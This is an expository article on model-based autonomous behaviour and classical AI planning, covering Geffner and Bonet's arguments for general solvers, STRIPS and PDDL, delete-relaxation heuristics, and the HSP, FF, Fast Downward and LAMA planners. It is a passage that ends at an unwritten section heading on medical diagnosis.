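# Model-based autonomous behaviour: specifying models for general solvers instead of hand-coding programs

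## Hand-written programs, learned controllers and solved models

Model-based autonomous behaviour is an approach in artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer works out what an agent should do from an explicit description of the agent's problem, called a model. The model specifies the possible states of the world, what each action does, what the sensors report, what is uncertain, and the goal. A solver is a general program that can solve any model of a given class, and a planner is a solver for problems of goal-directed action. The usual alternatives are to write the agent's behaviour by hand or to let a learning algorithm derive it from experience.

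Hector Geffner, a planning researcher, made much of the case for this approach in a series of essays while at the Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. *The Model-based Approach to Autonomous Behavior* (Geffner, 2010) begins with the question of which action to do next, which every autonomous agent faces at every step. The agent's controller is whatever selects that action, and it can come from a programmer, from experience, or from a model.

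### One robot, three controllers

The Gripper problem, a standard test problem that Blai Bonet uses in his lecture *Developing Autonomous Systems in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), illustrates the difference. A robot with two grippers must carry balls from room B to room A, and each gripper can hold one ball.

In Geffner's description, a programmer who writes the program by hand solves the problem in his head, and the program expresses the solution. For this job, the robot might be programmed to go to B, fill both grippers, go to A, empty them, and repeat until B is empty. The routine is short and easy to read, but it covers only what its author thought of. If someone leaves a ball in a third room, the robot never goes there.

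In the learning approach, the robot is trained rather than given a routine. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions, receives a reward whenever a ball arrives in A, and over many attempts adjusts a function that maps situations to actions. In supervised learning, it copies a teacher's examples. The controller is model-free if the robot neither builds nor uses a model of how actions change the world. Geffner thought in 2010 that learning had the greatest promise of the three approaches, but he found the existing methods limited in scope. Reinforcement learning in particular had no principled way to handle an agent that cannot observe the full state of its surroundings.

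In the model-based approach, a person describes the problem and a planner finds the solution. Bonet's version needs three actions: move, pick and drop. To pick up a ball, the robot must be in the same room as the ball and the gripper must be free. Afterwards, the gripper carries the ball, and the ball is no longer in the room. The planner takes these descriptions, the starting positions and the goal as input. For three balls, with the robot starting in A, the shortest plan has ten actions (four moves, three picks, three drops). Adding a third room requires one new name and one new fact in the description. The planner then computes a new plan without modification to the planner itself.

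*From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2025) contrasts a solver, which can predict the effects of its actions and plan ahead but needs knowledge of its environment, with a model-free controller, which can act without that knowledge but must explore and cannot plan.

The three approaches overlap in practice. Geffner points out that a learning system is often flexible because it has learned a model, which it still needs some way to solve. He also compares the approaches to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "Darwinian", "Skinnerian" and "Popperian" creatures, which are respectively hardwired, able to learn, and able to use models.

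### Why the early programs did not generalise

Through the 1960s and 1970s, AI researchers mostly wrote programs by hand. *Artificial Intelligence: From Programs to Solvers* (Geffner, 2013) describes how they worked. A researcher picked a task, such as understanding stories or analysing circuits, used introspection or interviewed an expert to find out how people do it, and captured the reasoning in a program. Researchers treated the program as a theory of the task and usually tested it on some examples. Running code was the mark of serious work, and in 1995 the editors of *Computers and Thought*, a 1963 collection of early AI papers, dismissed everything else as "talk, philosophy not science".

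Geffner says that many good ideas came out of this period, but that the programs tended to fail on cases the programmer had not foreseen. He is bothered most by how little anyone could learn from the failures. If a story-understanding program failed on a story set in a restaurant, its author could always reply that the program lacked some fact about restaurants and add that fact, so no failure ever counted against the theory.

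Some researchers responded by narrowing the subject until they could write down everything relevant to it. The resulting expert systems performed at expert level in one domain and were not claimed to work outside it. Other researchers treated their programs as demonstrations of a capability that the programs did not deliver, and Geffner considers such demonstrations to have limited scientific value. Still others tried to write down the missing knowledge. The best-known attempt is Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to encode common sense by hand. Geffner judged in 2013 that such projects had not yet helped to deliver general intelligence.

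The 1971 Turing Award lecture by John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, was about the same problem. He was never satisfied with the text, and in 1986 he wrote a replacement. *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* describes two symptoms. A small addition to the idea behind a program often forces a complete rewrite, starting with the data structures, and no one knew how to build a general database of common-sense knowledge that any program could use. For example, such a database might state that birds can fly. A careful author can make exceptions for penguins and dead birds, but someone can always think of another, such as a bird with its feet encased in concrete. McCarthy hoped that new logics, in which a bird can fly unless something is abnormal, would help, but even with them he found the general database elusive.

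For McCarthy, the key problem was finding a language rich enough for common-sense facts. Geffner sets that problem aside and seeks generality elsewhere. STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, describes an action by the facts it requires and the facts it makes true or false. McCarthy regretted that this was "much more special" than the logic he wanted, whereas Geffner considers such a restriction necessary for progress. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence Planning* (2002), he argues that a general problem solver needs a clearly defined scope, because otherwise nobody can design either the language for stating problems or the algorithms for solving them.

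McCarthy's account of the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon first proposed in 1957, supports this. He credits it as the first system to separate the handling of goals and subgoals from any particular subject. It treated problems as the transformation of one expression into another by permitted rules, and McCarthy thought it failed as a general solver because problems do not generally take that form. Geffner's approach defines mathematically, in advance, which form the problems must take.

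### The basic state model

Geffner and Bonet (2013), in *A Concise Introduction to Models and Methods for Automated Planning*, build most of planning on one definition. A basic state model consists of:

- a finite set S of states;
- a known initial state s₀ in S;
- a non-empty set of goal states within S;
- for each state s, the set A(s) of actions that the agent can apply there;
- a transition function f(a, s), which gives the single state that follows when the agent does action a in state s;
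- a positive cost c(a, s) for doing a in s.

A plan is a sequence of actions a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ that produces a sequence of states s₀, …, sₙ. Each aᵢ must belong to A(sᵢ), each next state sᵢ₊₁ must equal f(aᵢ, sᵢ), and sₙ must be a goal state. A plan's cost is the sum of its action costs, and a plan is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost.

In Gripper, a state records which room the robot is in and whether each ball is in room A, room B, the left gripper or the right gripper. With three balls, there are 88 states. If every action costs 1, the ten-action plan is optimal.

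This is the model of classical planning. The agent knows where it starts and each action has only one outcome, so it doesn't need to observe the world while acting. Relaxing these assumptions gives the other standard models. The Markov decision process (MDP) and its partially observable version (POMDP) represent uncertainty with probabilities, while conformant and contingent planning represent it with sets of possibilities.

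| Model | What changes | Form of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planning | Nothing | A fixed sequence of actions |
| Conformant planning | Classical planning with several possible initial states, several possible outcomes of an action, or both; no sensing | A fixed sequence that reaches the goal in every possible case |
| Contingent planning | Conformant planning with sensors that give partial information | An action for each belief state, here the set of states still possible |
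| MDP | Classical planning with a probability for each outcome of an action; the agent sees the state that results | A policy: an action for each state |
| POMDP | An MDP with a hidden state and noisy observations of known probability | A policy: an action for each belief state, here a probability distribution over states |

The form of the solution depends on what the agent can observe. A fixed list of steps is enough if the agent gets no useful observations. Otherwise, the right step depends on the observations, so the solution has to cover the different ones the agent may get.

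The choice between sets of possible outcomes and probabilities also matters. Suppose the robot's gripper sometimes slips when picking up a ball. If the model records only that a slip is possible, the gripper could slip every time, so the worst-case number of attempts is infinite. If the model gives each attempt an independent one-in-two chance of success, the expected number of attempts is two. Geffner and Bonet give the example of a cook who breaks eggs that may be good or bad until there are enough good ones for an omelette.

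### What a general solver can and cannot do

Bonet's simplest example of a solver is a program for linear equations. In the example problem, John is three times as old as Peter, and in ten years he will be twice as old. This can be written as J = 3P and J + 10 = 2(P + 10), and any program for linear equations returns P = 10 and J = 30. The program contains nothing about ages, so it can also be used for problems about prices or voltages.

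A classical planner is general in that it must accept every problem that fits the classical model, including problems from subjects its author never considered. The hand-written Gripper routine is general only in that it handles any number of balls. Geffner and Bonet draw the same contrast for stacking toy blocks, where a simple strategy (put the misplaced blocks on the table, then build the towers from the bottom up) solves every instance but is useless for anything else.

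Planning models, unlike linear equations, are hard for a computer to solve because people write them in a compact form. A description with n yes-or-no variables takes little space but can represent 2ⁿ states. Standard route-finding algorithms run in time polynomial in the number of states, and therefore exponential in the number of variables. With 100 variables there are more than 10³⁰ states, and a computer that visits ten million of them a second would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ years to visit them all.

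Better algorithms help on many problems, but researchers don't expect any algorithm to be fast on all of them. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, notes that deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most theorists believe that such problems can't all be solved in polynomial time. The richer models are at least as hard, since each includes classical planning as the special case in which nothing is uncertain. Some are much harder. Bonet lists POMDPs without a limit on the number of steps as undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer for all of them.

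These complexity results concern the worst case. Large problems are not necessarily hard, as Geffner stresses, and a good solver should not fail merely because a problem is large. Gripper with a hundred balls has more than 2¹⁰¹ states, yet a child could solve it. The solver has to find and exploit the problem's structure without hints from a person, which classical planners do mainly with cost estimates derived from the problem description. By 2010, according to Geffner, such planners could quickly produce good plans for problems with hundreds of actions and variables. Geffner and Bonet argue that the complexity results rule out a planner that is efficient on every problem from every domain, but not one that solves infinitely many problems from both familiar and new domains. They are responding to some writers who have taken the results as evidence that neither people nor machines can have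 general planning abilities.

Geffner also separates solvers from architectures, which are general schemes for organising software, such as rule-based systems. An architecture can often express anything a computer can compute, but someone has to program it. A solver accepts a narrower range of problems and must solve them unaided. (He calls the solvers' models decidable in general, which is not true of the POMDPs on Bonet's list.) Because a solver works unaided, researchers learn more from its failures. When a rule-based program fails on a new case, they naturally suspect the rules somebody wrote. When a planner runs out of time on a properly stated problem, the fault lies in the algorithm, because the problem statement contains everything the planner needs. Another team can then run its own algorithm on the same problem and compare the results.

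Planning researchers test their planners in regular competitions, on problem domains that the planners' developers have not seen. Geffner says this practice separates ideas that work from ideas that only look good. He admits that the benchmarks are always limited and biased, and that they sometimes discourage work that would not improve scores.

A planner can solve the stated problem perfectly and the robot can still fail because the model is wrong. Geffner does not discuss this limit of the argument at length. Such a failure does point to missing knowledge, much as in the 1970s, but an engineer can now tell whether the model or the solver is at fault by checking whether the plan is correct for the model.

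### The critics of the 1980s

By the early 1980s the older style of AI had reached an impasse. Geffner (2012), in the slides of a talk titled *Artificial Intelligence*, lists among its critics the philosopher John Haugeland, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the PDP Group, a circle of neural-network researchers. He thinks each had a real point about the AI of the time, and that much of the dispute is now out of date.

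Haugeland criticized "Good Old-Fashioned AI" for identifying intelligence with the application of rules. The damaging version of this objection is that if a further rule decides when a rule applies, that rule needs another, and so on without end. Geffner concedes that intelligence cannot be rules "all the way down", but replies that a planner chooses between options using a quick numerical estimate of the distance to the goal, without any further rule. He also likens these estimates to gut feelings, which is suggestive but much more speculative. His reply stops the regress inside the planner, but it does not explain how the person who wrote the model decided which facts mattered, and a follower of Haugeland could fairly raise the objection there.

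In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) rejected, on engineering grounds, the division of a robot into modules that pass descriptions of the world to one another. He built his robots from parallel "activity producers", each connected directly to the world through perception and action, and reported that they ran without supervision in standard office environments. A robot that keeps sensing the room does not need an internal map, which can go out of date. Readers often took him to reject all representation. The retrospective *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his later correction, in which he accepted "representations which are partial models of the world" but still rejected explicit goals.

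Geffner accepts that AI had to connect intelligence to action, and argues that planning now does this. A planner produces a controller, which may be a policy that maps each observed state directly to an action. A robot running such a policy deliberates no more than Brooks's machines did. The remaining disagreement is over explicit goals. They let a user redirect the Gripper robot by changing one line, but a machine that does the same job indefinitely has little need to be redirected. *Intelligence without Robots* separately disputed Brooks's further claim that AI research should rest on mobile robots, and proposed operating systems and databases as cheaper real-world test beds.

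The neural-network researchers argued that logical inference is rigid and intractable, while real intelligence handles partial and noisy evidence through soft inference and learning. Geffner agrees that pure logic cannot handle noise naturally, but replies that the newer models can. Bayesian networks (models of how probabilities depend on one another) and MDPs have uncertainty built in, and their variables need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, as happens when the models are learned from data. Logic and probability are also less opposed than they once were, since some of the best exact solvers for Bayesian networks use methods from logic.

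This answers the complaint about noise better than the complaint about learning. By 2018 Geffner was opening his argument with the success of learned programs at chess and Go. He still thought that learning produced black boxes that lacked the flexibility and transparency of model-based methods, but he now wanted to integrate learners and solvers tightly.

### Someone still has to write the model

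Someone using a solver must still specify the problem, and Geffner lists this as a drawback in every version of his argument. He defended the approach in 2002 by arguing that describing a problem at a high level is usually simpler than spelling out a procedure for solving it. A general solver is therefore worthwhile if its solutions are not much worse or slower than those of a specialised program, or if the specialised program is too cumbersome to write. Gripper is easy to describe, with three actions and a handful of facts, but a hospital or a busy street would be harder.

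In the same essay he acknowledged that practitioners probably preferred planners that used hand-written, domain-specific advice in addition to the problem description, and that planning tools still had limited use outside universities. A person writing a model can also leave things out, as the early programmers did. If the model omits the fact that one of the balls is too heavy for the gripper, the planner will return the same ten-action plan as before, and the robot will get stuck when it tries to pick up that ball.

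The obvious remedy is to have a machine learn the model from experience. In 2013 Geffner listed this among the open problems. He wrote that researchers had made considerable progress when the states were given and only the probabilities and rewards were unknown, but that learning the states themselves was harder.

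## Classical planning: finding action sequences from a written model

In classical planning, someone writes a short model, and a general program then has to find a plan. The model names the objects, lists the facts that hold at the start and the facts wanted at the end, and describes what each action requires and changes. In a small delivery problem, for example, a truck and a package start at location A, and the goal is to have the package at B and the truck back at A. The truck can drive between A and B, and it can load or unload the package at either location. The shortest plan has four actions: load, drive to B, unload, drive back to A.

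### STRIPS and PDDL

The standard way to describe such actions comes from *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a problem solver designed at SRI, a research institute in California, for a robot that moves between places and pushes boxes. An earlier system by Cordell Green stated the whole task in logic and left a theorem prover to find the solution. It does not follow from logic alone that a box stays put when the robot drives past it, so the programmer had to write an axiom saying so, and the theorem prover might have to apply that axiom again after every move. Researchers call this the frame problem. *STRIPS* gets around it by describing each action only by the facts that the action changes and assuming that every other fact stays the same.

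In the form that planners use today, a state is simply the set of facts that are true in it. An action *a* consists of three sets of facts:

- the preconditions Pre(a), which must all be true before the action;
- the add list Add(a), which the action makes true;
- the delete list Del(a), which the action makes false.

Doing *a* in state *s* removes the facts in Del(a) and adds those in Add(a), giving the new state s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a). The 1970 design also allowed general logical formulas in states and used a theorem prover to check preconditions. The simple version of the language keeps the add and delete lists but not the general formulas.

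PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the common file format for these descriptions. Drew McDermott and colleagues wrote it in 1998, the year of the first international planning competition. In PDDL the truck's drive action looks like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters   (?from ?to)
  :precondition (truck-at ?from)
  :effect       (and (truck-at ?to)
                     (not (truck-at ?from))))
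```

The names with question marks are variables. The planner replaces them with the problem's locations, which gives one action for driving from A to B and another for driving back. The line with "not" is the delete list. A second file gives the objects, the initial facts and the goal, so the same action descriptions work for two locations or two hundred. Fuller versions of PDDL also allow conditions with "or" and "for all", effects that depend on the current state, and action costs.

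The planner makes no use of what the names mean, so it would do the same computation if someone replaced "truck-at" with a nonsense word throughout both files. Only the way the preconditions and effects fit together can guide its search.

### Why ordinary path-finding is too slow

Geffner and Bonet treat classical planning as finding a route on a map. Each state is a point, each action is a one-way road from one state to another, and a plan is a route from the initial state to a goal state. The planner starts with only the action descriptions, not the map, so it generates each state's neighbours when it reaches that state.

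Dijkstra's algorithm, the textbook method for finding shortest routes, visits states in order of their distance from the start. It would solve the delivery problem at once, because the truck has two possible positions and the package has three (at A, at B or in the truck), which makes only six states. With *n* packages there are 2 × 3ⁿ states, or more than 10²⁴ for fifty packages. A truck with unlimited capacity can still deliver all fifty in 102 actions, by loading everything, driving over, unloading everything and driving back. But the goal is the state farthest from the start, so Dijkstra's algorithm would visit every other state first. Geffner concludes that searching such graphs requires a sense of direction towards the goal.

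Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, so researchers don't expect any method to work well on every problem. Part of the difficulty is that a problem with a short description can require an enormously long plan. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* discs, so the shortest plan for thirty discs has over a billion steps. A program can determine whether a plan exists with a modest amount of memory, because it can follow a possible plan state by state without storing all of it. Geffner notes that the question becomes NP-complete if the problem sets a fixed limit on the length of the plan. Such a plan is quick to check, but finding it can take exponential time with every known method.

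Practical planners work because the problems people give them are mostly much easier than this. Hoffmann and Nebel (2011) point out in *The FF Planning System*, first published in 2001, that for almost all the benchmark domains of the time, a program could in principle find a plan in polynomial time, though not necessarily the shortest one. A good benchmark score is therefore evidence that a planner finds simple structure in problems that have it, but much weaker evidence about how it handles problems that don't.

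### The delete relaxation

A heuristic h(s) guides the search by quickly estimating the cost of reaching the goal from state *s*. In a route-finding program, a programmer would use the straight-line distance. A planner has to derive its heuristic from the PDDL files, which may describe a domain the planner's author never thought about.

Most successful planners have computed the estimate by solving an easier version of the problem and taking the length of that solution. The easier version, called the delete relaxation, keeps every action's preconditions and add list but empties its delete list. In the drive action above, this means removing the line with "not", so a truck that drives from A to B is then at B and also still at A. The relaxed problem is an inaccurate model of the world, but the planner uses it only to rank states, and Geffner stresses that accuracy isn't its purpose.

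For the delivery problem, the planner starts with the facts that are true, and in each round it applies every action whose preconditions have appeared so far.

1. At the start, the truck is at A and the package is at A.
2. After one round, the package is also in the truck (load) and the truck is also at B (drive).
3. After two rounds, the package is also at B (unload), and both goal facts have appeared.

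Facts only accumulate, so the process stops after at most as many rounds as there are actions. If it stops without reaching the goal, the real problem has no solution, since any real plan would also work in the relaxed problem.

The relaxed problem is easy because it splits into separate subgoals. If one sequence of actions achieves G₁ and another achieves G₂, then doing the first and then the second achieves both in the relaxed problem, because the first can't remove a precondition that the second needs and the second can't undo G₁. A planner can therefore find a way to reach each fact separately and join the results.

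This fails in the real problem, as the delivery example shows. The goal has two parts. For "package at B", the sequence is load, drive to B, unload. For "truck at A", the sequence is empty because the truck is already there. Joined together, they give a three-action plan that solves the relaxed problem. In the real problem, driving to B deletes the fact that the truck is at A, so the plan also needs a drive back. The relaxed plan omits this return trip because the relaxation removes that deletion, the only part of the description that makes the trip necessary.

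### Four estimates

The relaxed problem's most accurate estimate is the cost of its lowest-cost solution, written h⁺. Here h⁺ is 3 and the true cost is 4. h⁺ never exceeds the true cost. Finding some relaxed plan is easy, but finding the lowest-cost one is NP-hard. Plans for separate subgoals can share actions, and finding the best way to share them is as hard as the set-covering problem, which is to cover a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible.

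So planners approximate. Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, define the cost g(p) of a single fact *p* from state *s*. With every action costing 1, the definition is:

- g(p) = 0 if *p* is true in *s*;
- otherwise, g(p) = 1 + the smallest value of g(Pre(a)) among the actions *a* that add *p*.

The additive heuristic, h-add, estimates the cost of a set of facts, such as an action's preconditions or the whole goal, by summing the costs of the individual facts. The max heuristic, h-max, uses the highest of those costs instead. A program can compute either one with repeated passes over the actions, much as it would compute shortest paths, in time polynomial in the number of facts and actions.

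In the example, "package in the truck" and "truck at B" each have a value of 1, and unloading at B needs both. Under h-add, "package at B" therefore has a value of 1 + (1 + 1) = 3. The other goal, "truck at A", has a value of 0, so the total is 3. Under h-max, "package at B" has a value of 1 + max(1, 1) = 2, and the total is max(2, 0) = 2.

The remaining estimate is the relaxed-plan heuristic of Hoffmann and Nebel. The planner builds up the facts in rounds, as above, and then works backwards from the goal. For each goal fact, it picks an action that adds it, then picks actions that add that action's preconditions, and so on until it reaches facts that are already true. The estimate is the number of actions picked, which is 3 here (unload, load, drive). Hoffmann and Nebel prove that the backward pass never has to revise a choice, because without delete lists no two actions can interfere. The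 result is a relaxed plan, though not always the shortest.

Following the real plan from state to state shows what the estimates are like as a guide:

| State | True cost left | h⁺ and relaxed plan | h-add | h-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After loading | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After driving to B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| After unloading | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After driving back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

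When the truck drives to B, h⁺ stays at 2 although the goal is one step closer. The estimate includes the return trip only now, because the truck has actually left A. A planner has to search its way through stretches like this, where the estimate doesn't fall.

h-add and h⁺ agree for one package but not for ten packages going from A to B. The shortest real plan then has 22 actions (ten loads, ten unloads and two drives), and h⁺, the length of the shortest relaxed plan, is 21. h-add is 30 because it counts the same drive once for each package, and h-max is still 2 because it considers only one package. The additive heuristic can therefore overestimate, while the max heuristic never does but is often too low to give much guidance.

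The A* search algorithm always continues from the state with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost to go. It returns a lowest-cost plan if the heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost. h-add can overestimate, so it doesn't provide this guarantee. h-max never overestimates, but with an estimate of 2 for a 22-step problem, A* would do little better than Dijkstra's algorithm.

None of these errors can produce a wrong plan, because the planner uses the relaxed problem only to decide where to look next and applies the real actions, including their delete lists, as it searches. A bad estimate slows the search. The finished plan also determines every state that will follow, assuming the model is right, and a much simpler program can check the plan by applying its actions in order. The planner does not ensure that the final state meets conditions the goal leaves out. If the user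 deletes "truck at A" from the goal, the plan ends with the truck at B.

### From HSP to FF

Before the late 1990s, few planning researchers searched through states in this way. Divide-and-conquer methods and searches through partly finished plans were more common. In 1995 Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst introduced Graphplan, which builds a layered graph of the facts that could be true at each time step and was far faster than any earlier planner. Translating planning problems into logical formulas for a SAT solver also worked well. Bonet and Geffner credit McDermott with one of the first proposals to derive a heuristic from the problem description. They made a similar proposal with Gábor Loerincs at about the same time. McDermott's method worked backwards from the goal until it reached facts that already held, then used the resulting graph to estimate the distance to the goal and mark which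 actions looked useful.

HSP (Heuristic Search Planner), Bonet and Geffner's system, used h-add in the 1998 competition. From the current state, it moved to the next state with the lowest estimate, breaking ties at random, and restarted if it went too long without progress. The other three planners in the STRIPS track used ideas from Graphplan, and one of them, Blackbox, combined these with a SAT solver. The first round had 140 problems and the second had 15, both from several domains.

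| Planner | Solved, round 1 | Average time (s) | Solved, round 2 | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 82 | 35.48 | 9 | 25.87 |
| STAN | 64 | 55.41 | 7 | 1.33 |
| Blackbox | 63 | 1.49 | 8 | 2.46 |
| IPP | 63 | 7.40 | 11 | 17.37 |

Bonet and Geffner claim only that HSP was competitive, and the figures support that. HSP solved clearly more problems in the large round, but IPP beat it in the small one. The average times are hard to compare because each covers only the problems that planner solved, so a planner that solves harder problems will look slower. The planners also had different objectives, since the other three minimised the number of time steps, with several actions allowed in each step, whereas HSP accepted any plan it found.

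Bonet and Geffner acknowledge that many of HSP's design choices were ad hoc and meant to do well in the contest. Its search could also miss existing solutions. Their next version, HSP2, kept a list of all the states it had found and always continued from the one with the lowest value of g + W·h, where g is the cost so far, h is the estimated remaining cost and W is a weight they set to 5. With W = 1 this is A*. A larger weight makes the search head more directly for the goal and usually gives a longer plan. They tested HSP2 on six domains with a limit of ten minutes per problem and found it more reliable than HSP and the two Graphplan-based planners they ran beside it.

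In 1999 Henry Kautz and Bart Selman still expected the logical approach to prevail, predicting that progress in SAT solving would make research on planning methods superfluous. The following year Hoffmann and Nebel's FF (Fast-Forward) outperformed every other fully automatic planner at the second competition. This comparison excludes planners that used hand-written advice about each domain, which the organisers also admitted.

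FF improved on HSP in several ways. It replaced h-add with the relaxed plan, so shared actions were no longer counted more than once. It also changed the search to look at all states one step from the current state, then two steps, and so on, until it finds one with a strictly lower estimate. FF then moves to that state and never backtracks. In the delivery problem, FF loads the package, finds that driving to B doesn't lower the estimate, looks one step further, and commits to driving and unloading together.

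The idea that most influenced later planners was probably "helpful actions". FF uses the relaxed plan to estimate the distance to the goal, and also to narrow down what to do first. Suppose the robot in Gripper holds two balls and is about to carry them to the other room. It can move, drop the first ball or drop the second. The relaxed plan begins with the move, so FF considers only that. Considering only the first step of the relaxed plan would sometimes be too strict. If a robot arm is holding a block it needs to get rid of, the relaxed plan might put the block on top of one the arm needs next, since this does no harm without delete lists. FF therefore counts as helpful every available action that achieves one of the relaxed plan's first subgoals, which in this case includes putting the block on the table.

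FF also recovers some information about deletions. If it has just achieved part of the goal, and the relaxed plan for the rest contains an action that would undo that part in the real problem, FF abandons that branch, because this suggests that it achieved the part too early. For example, if the goal is to have A on B and B on C, this stops FF from stacking A on B first.

With these shortcuts, the search is no longer guaranteed to find a solution. Hoffmann and Nebel construct a problem with six actions, solvable in two steps, in which considering only helpful actions removes every solution. When the fast search fails, FF starts over with a slower search that doesn't use the shortcuts. Hoffmann and Nebel also admit that they developed FF by watching it run on eight benchmark domains, including Gripper and the blocks world, which biased the design towards similar problems. A competition corrects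 for this bias only to the extent that its problems differ from those benchmarks.

### Landmarks, Fast Downward and LAMA

Fast Downward, which won at the 2004 competition, changed how the planner represents the problem. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2006) describes a forward search like those of HSP and FF, except that it doesn't work directly on PDDL's yes-or-no facts. A translator first looks for groups of facts of which only one can be true at a time. The delivery problem has five yes-or-no facts (truck at A, truck at B, package at A, package at B, package in truck), which have 32 combinations, but only six can occur. The translator replaces these facts with one variable for the truck, with two values, and one for the package, with three. The rest of the program can then directly detect that the package has to pass through the truck to get from A to B.

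LAMA, by Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal, builds on Fast Downward and won the main track for non-optimal planning in 2008. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014; first published in 2010) describes the planner's distinctive feature as its use of landmarks, an idea that Julie Porteous, Laura Sebastia and Hoffmann had introduced in 2001. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan. In the delivery problem, the package must be in the truck at some point and the truck must be at B, though neither fact is part of the goal. LAMA finds landmarks before the search begins and steers towards states that have already achieved many of them. Landmarks don't solve the problem of the return trip, because the truck has already been at A, so the landmark "truck at A" already counts as achieved.

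LAMA uses both the landmark estimate and a version of FF's estimate. It keeps a separate queue of states for each and takes states from the queues in turn, so if one estimate is useless on a problem, the search can still progress with the other. It has further queues for states reached through helpful actions, known in LAMA as preferred operators. Whenever the search makes progress, these queues get priority for the next 1,000 states. Priority periods of 100 to 50,000 states worked about equally well.

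LAMA keeps searching after it has found a plan. Its first search is greedy and looks for any plan. LAMA then starts again from the initial state with a weighted search like that of HSP2, and lowers the weight each time it finds a lower-cost plan, until the user stops it or nothing is left to search.

The 2008 competition gave actions different costs and rewarded plans with low total cost, and LAMA won by a wide margin. This surprised Richter and Westphal, whose earlier experiments had found only a moderate benefit from landmarks. To find out why LAMA had won, they ran it on the competition problems with different features switched on and off. The repeated search improved the plans throughout. Landmarks helped moderately when all actions cost the same and a great deal when costs differed. Including costs in FF's estimate made the planner solve significantly fewer problems.

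Other planners had the same trouble with costs. The organisers included the old FF, which ignores costs, as a baseline, and every planner that considered costs, except LAMA, did worse than FF. One reason is that an estimate of the remaining cost can be nearly the same in most states, even when the goal is many steps away, and so give the search no direction. This happens in a competition domain called Openstacks, where every action except one is free. LAMA reduces the problem by also estimating the number of steps, and landmarks made up for much of the rest. The experiment is good evidence about why LAMA won, but LAMA's developers ran it themselves, on one year's problems.

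By then the delete relaxation was widely used. Koehler and Torralba, in the university lecture *Planning, Part II*, call it the most successful method of generating heuristics automatically and a key part of almost all the competition winners of the preceding decade. Some later planners combine it with width-based search, which prioritizes states containing facts the search has not encountered before.

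### Writing the strategy as well

In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, a person gives the planner more help by writing methods for breaking large tasks into smaller ones, as well as the actions themselves. In the delivery problem, one method for delivering a package might be to bring the truck to it, load the package, drive to the destination and unload it. Given the task "deliver the package, then return to A", the planner replaces each task with the steps of a suitable method until only basic actions remain. If several methods apply, it may have to try more than one.

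HTN planning can be much faster than classical planning. With fifty packages, the classical planner has those 10²⁴ states to search and relies on its heuristic to avoid nearly all of them. The HTN planner applies the delivery method fifty times and does almost no search. It never generates plans that drive an empty truck back and forth, because no method includes that behaviour.

But the plan can only be as good as the methods. With ten packages, the method above makes the truck carry them one at a time, which takes 40 actions instead of 22. An author could write a better method that loads everything first, but would then be doing part of the work that Geffner wanted to hand to the solver, and would have to do it again for each new domain. The methods can also go out of date. If the road closes and a ferry starts to run between A and B, somebody has to add the ferry's actions to the description.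 A classical planner can then use them in any plan, but the HTN planner will report that delivery is impossible until somebody also revises the methods.

HTN planning therefore falls between writing a program by hand and giving a model to a general solver. Bonet and Geffner consider hand-written control knowledge compatible with their own approach, and another way to close the gap between general planners and specialised programs. Restricting the planner can also be useful in itself. An organisation with approved procedures may not want a planner to invent new ones, however efficient, and methods are a direct way to prevent this.

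### Problems that defeat planners

Planners that rely on the delete relaxation do badly when deletions make a problem hard, most clearly when resources are limited. Suppose the truck has fuel for one trip, and driving deletes the fact that it has fuel. The truck can deliver the package but can't return, so the goal is impossible. The fuel never runs out in the relaxed problem, so h⁺ is still 3. With two locations, the planner soon tries every possibility and reports failure, but in a large road network it might spend hours exploring routes after the truck has already wasted the fuel it needed.

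A dead end is a state from which the goal cannot be reached. Hoffmann and Nebel prove that FF's basic search always succeeds if a problem has no dead ends. They also prove that deciding whether a problem has any is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself. FF often solved problems with dead ends by luck. When it failed, restarting it with random choices made no noticeable difference, and Hoffmann and Nebel concluded that the remaining problems had too many dead ends for random choices to avoid.

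Puzzles in which every move disturbs something else are difficult for a similar reason. In Rubik's Cube, putting one piece in place usually displaces others, so adding up or joining separate subgoals gives a poor estimate of the real distance to the solution. Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, has interacting goals and also dead ends, since a box pushed into a corner can never be moved out. Bonet and Geffner acknowledged in 2001 that the best general planners performed far worse than programs written for such puzzles, and called closing that gap the main challenge of the field.

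Finding an optimal plan is much harder than finding any plan. To prove that the ten-package delivery needs 22 actions, a planner has to rule out every plan with 21 or fewer. Even if it could compute h⁺ instantly, that would give a lower bound of only 21, so it would still have to rule out 21-action plans. This is why planners in LAMA's main track had to find good plans, but not necessarily optimal ones.

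A problem can also be too large for a planner even before the search starts. Most planners begin by filling in the variables of each action in every possible way. An action with four variables and 200 objects to choose from gives 1.6 billion combinations. Planners discard the ones that can never occur, but they can still run out of memory on a description that fits on two pages. Complicated preconditions add to the problem, because FF rewrites them into a simple form that can be exponentially longer. Richter and Westphal limited one step of LAMA's translation, the search for groups of mutually exclusive facts, to five minutes, and in 2008 the program reached that limit on some problems from a computer-security domain.

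## Medical diagnosis: from expert rules to Bayesian networks

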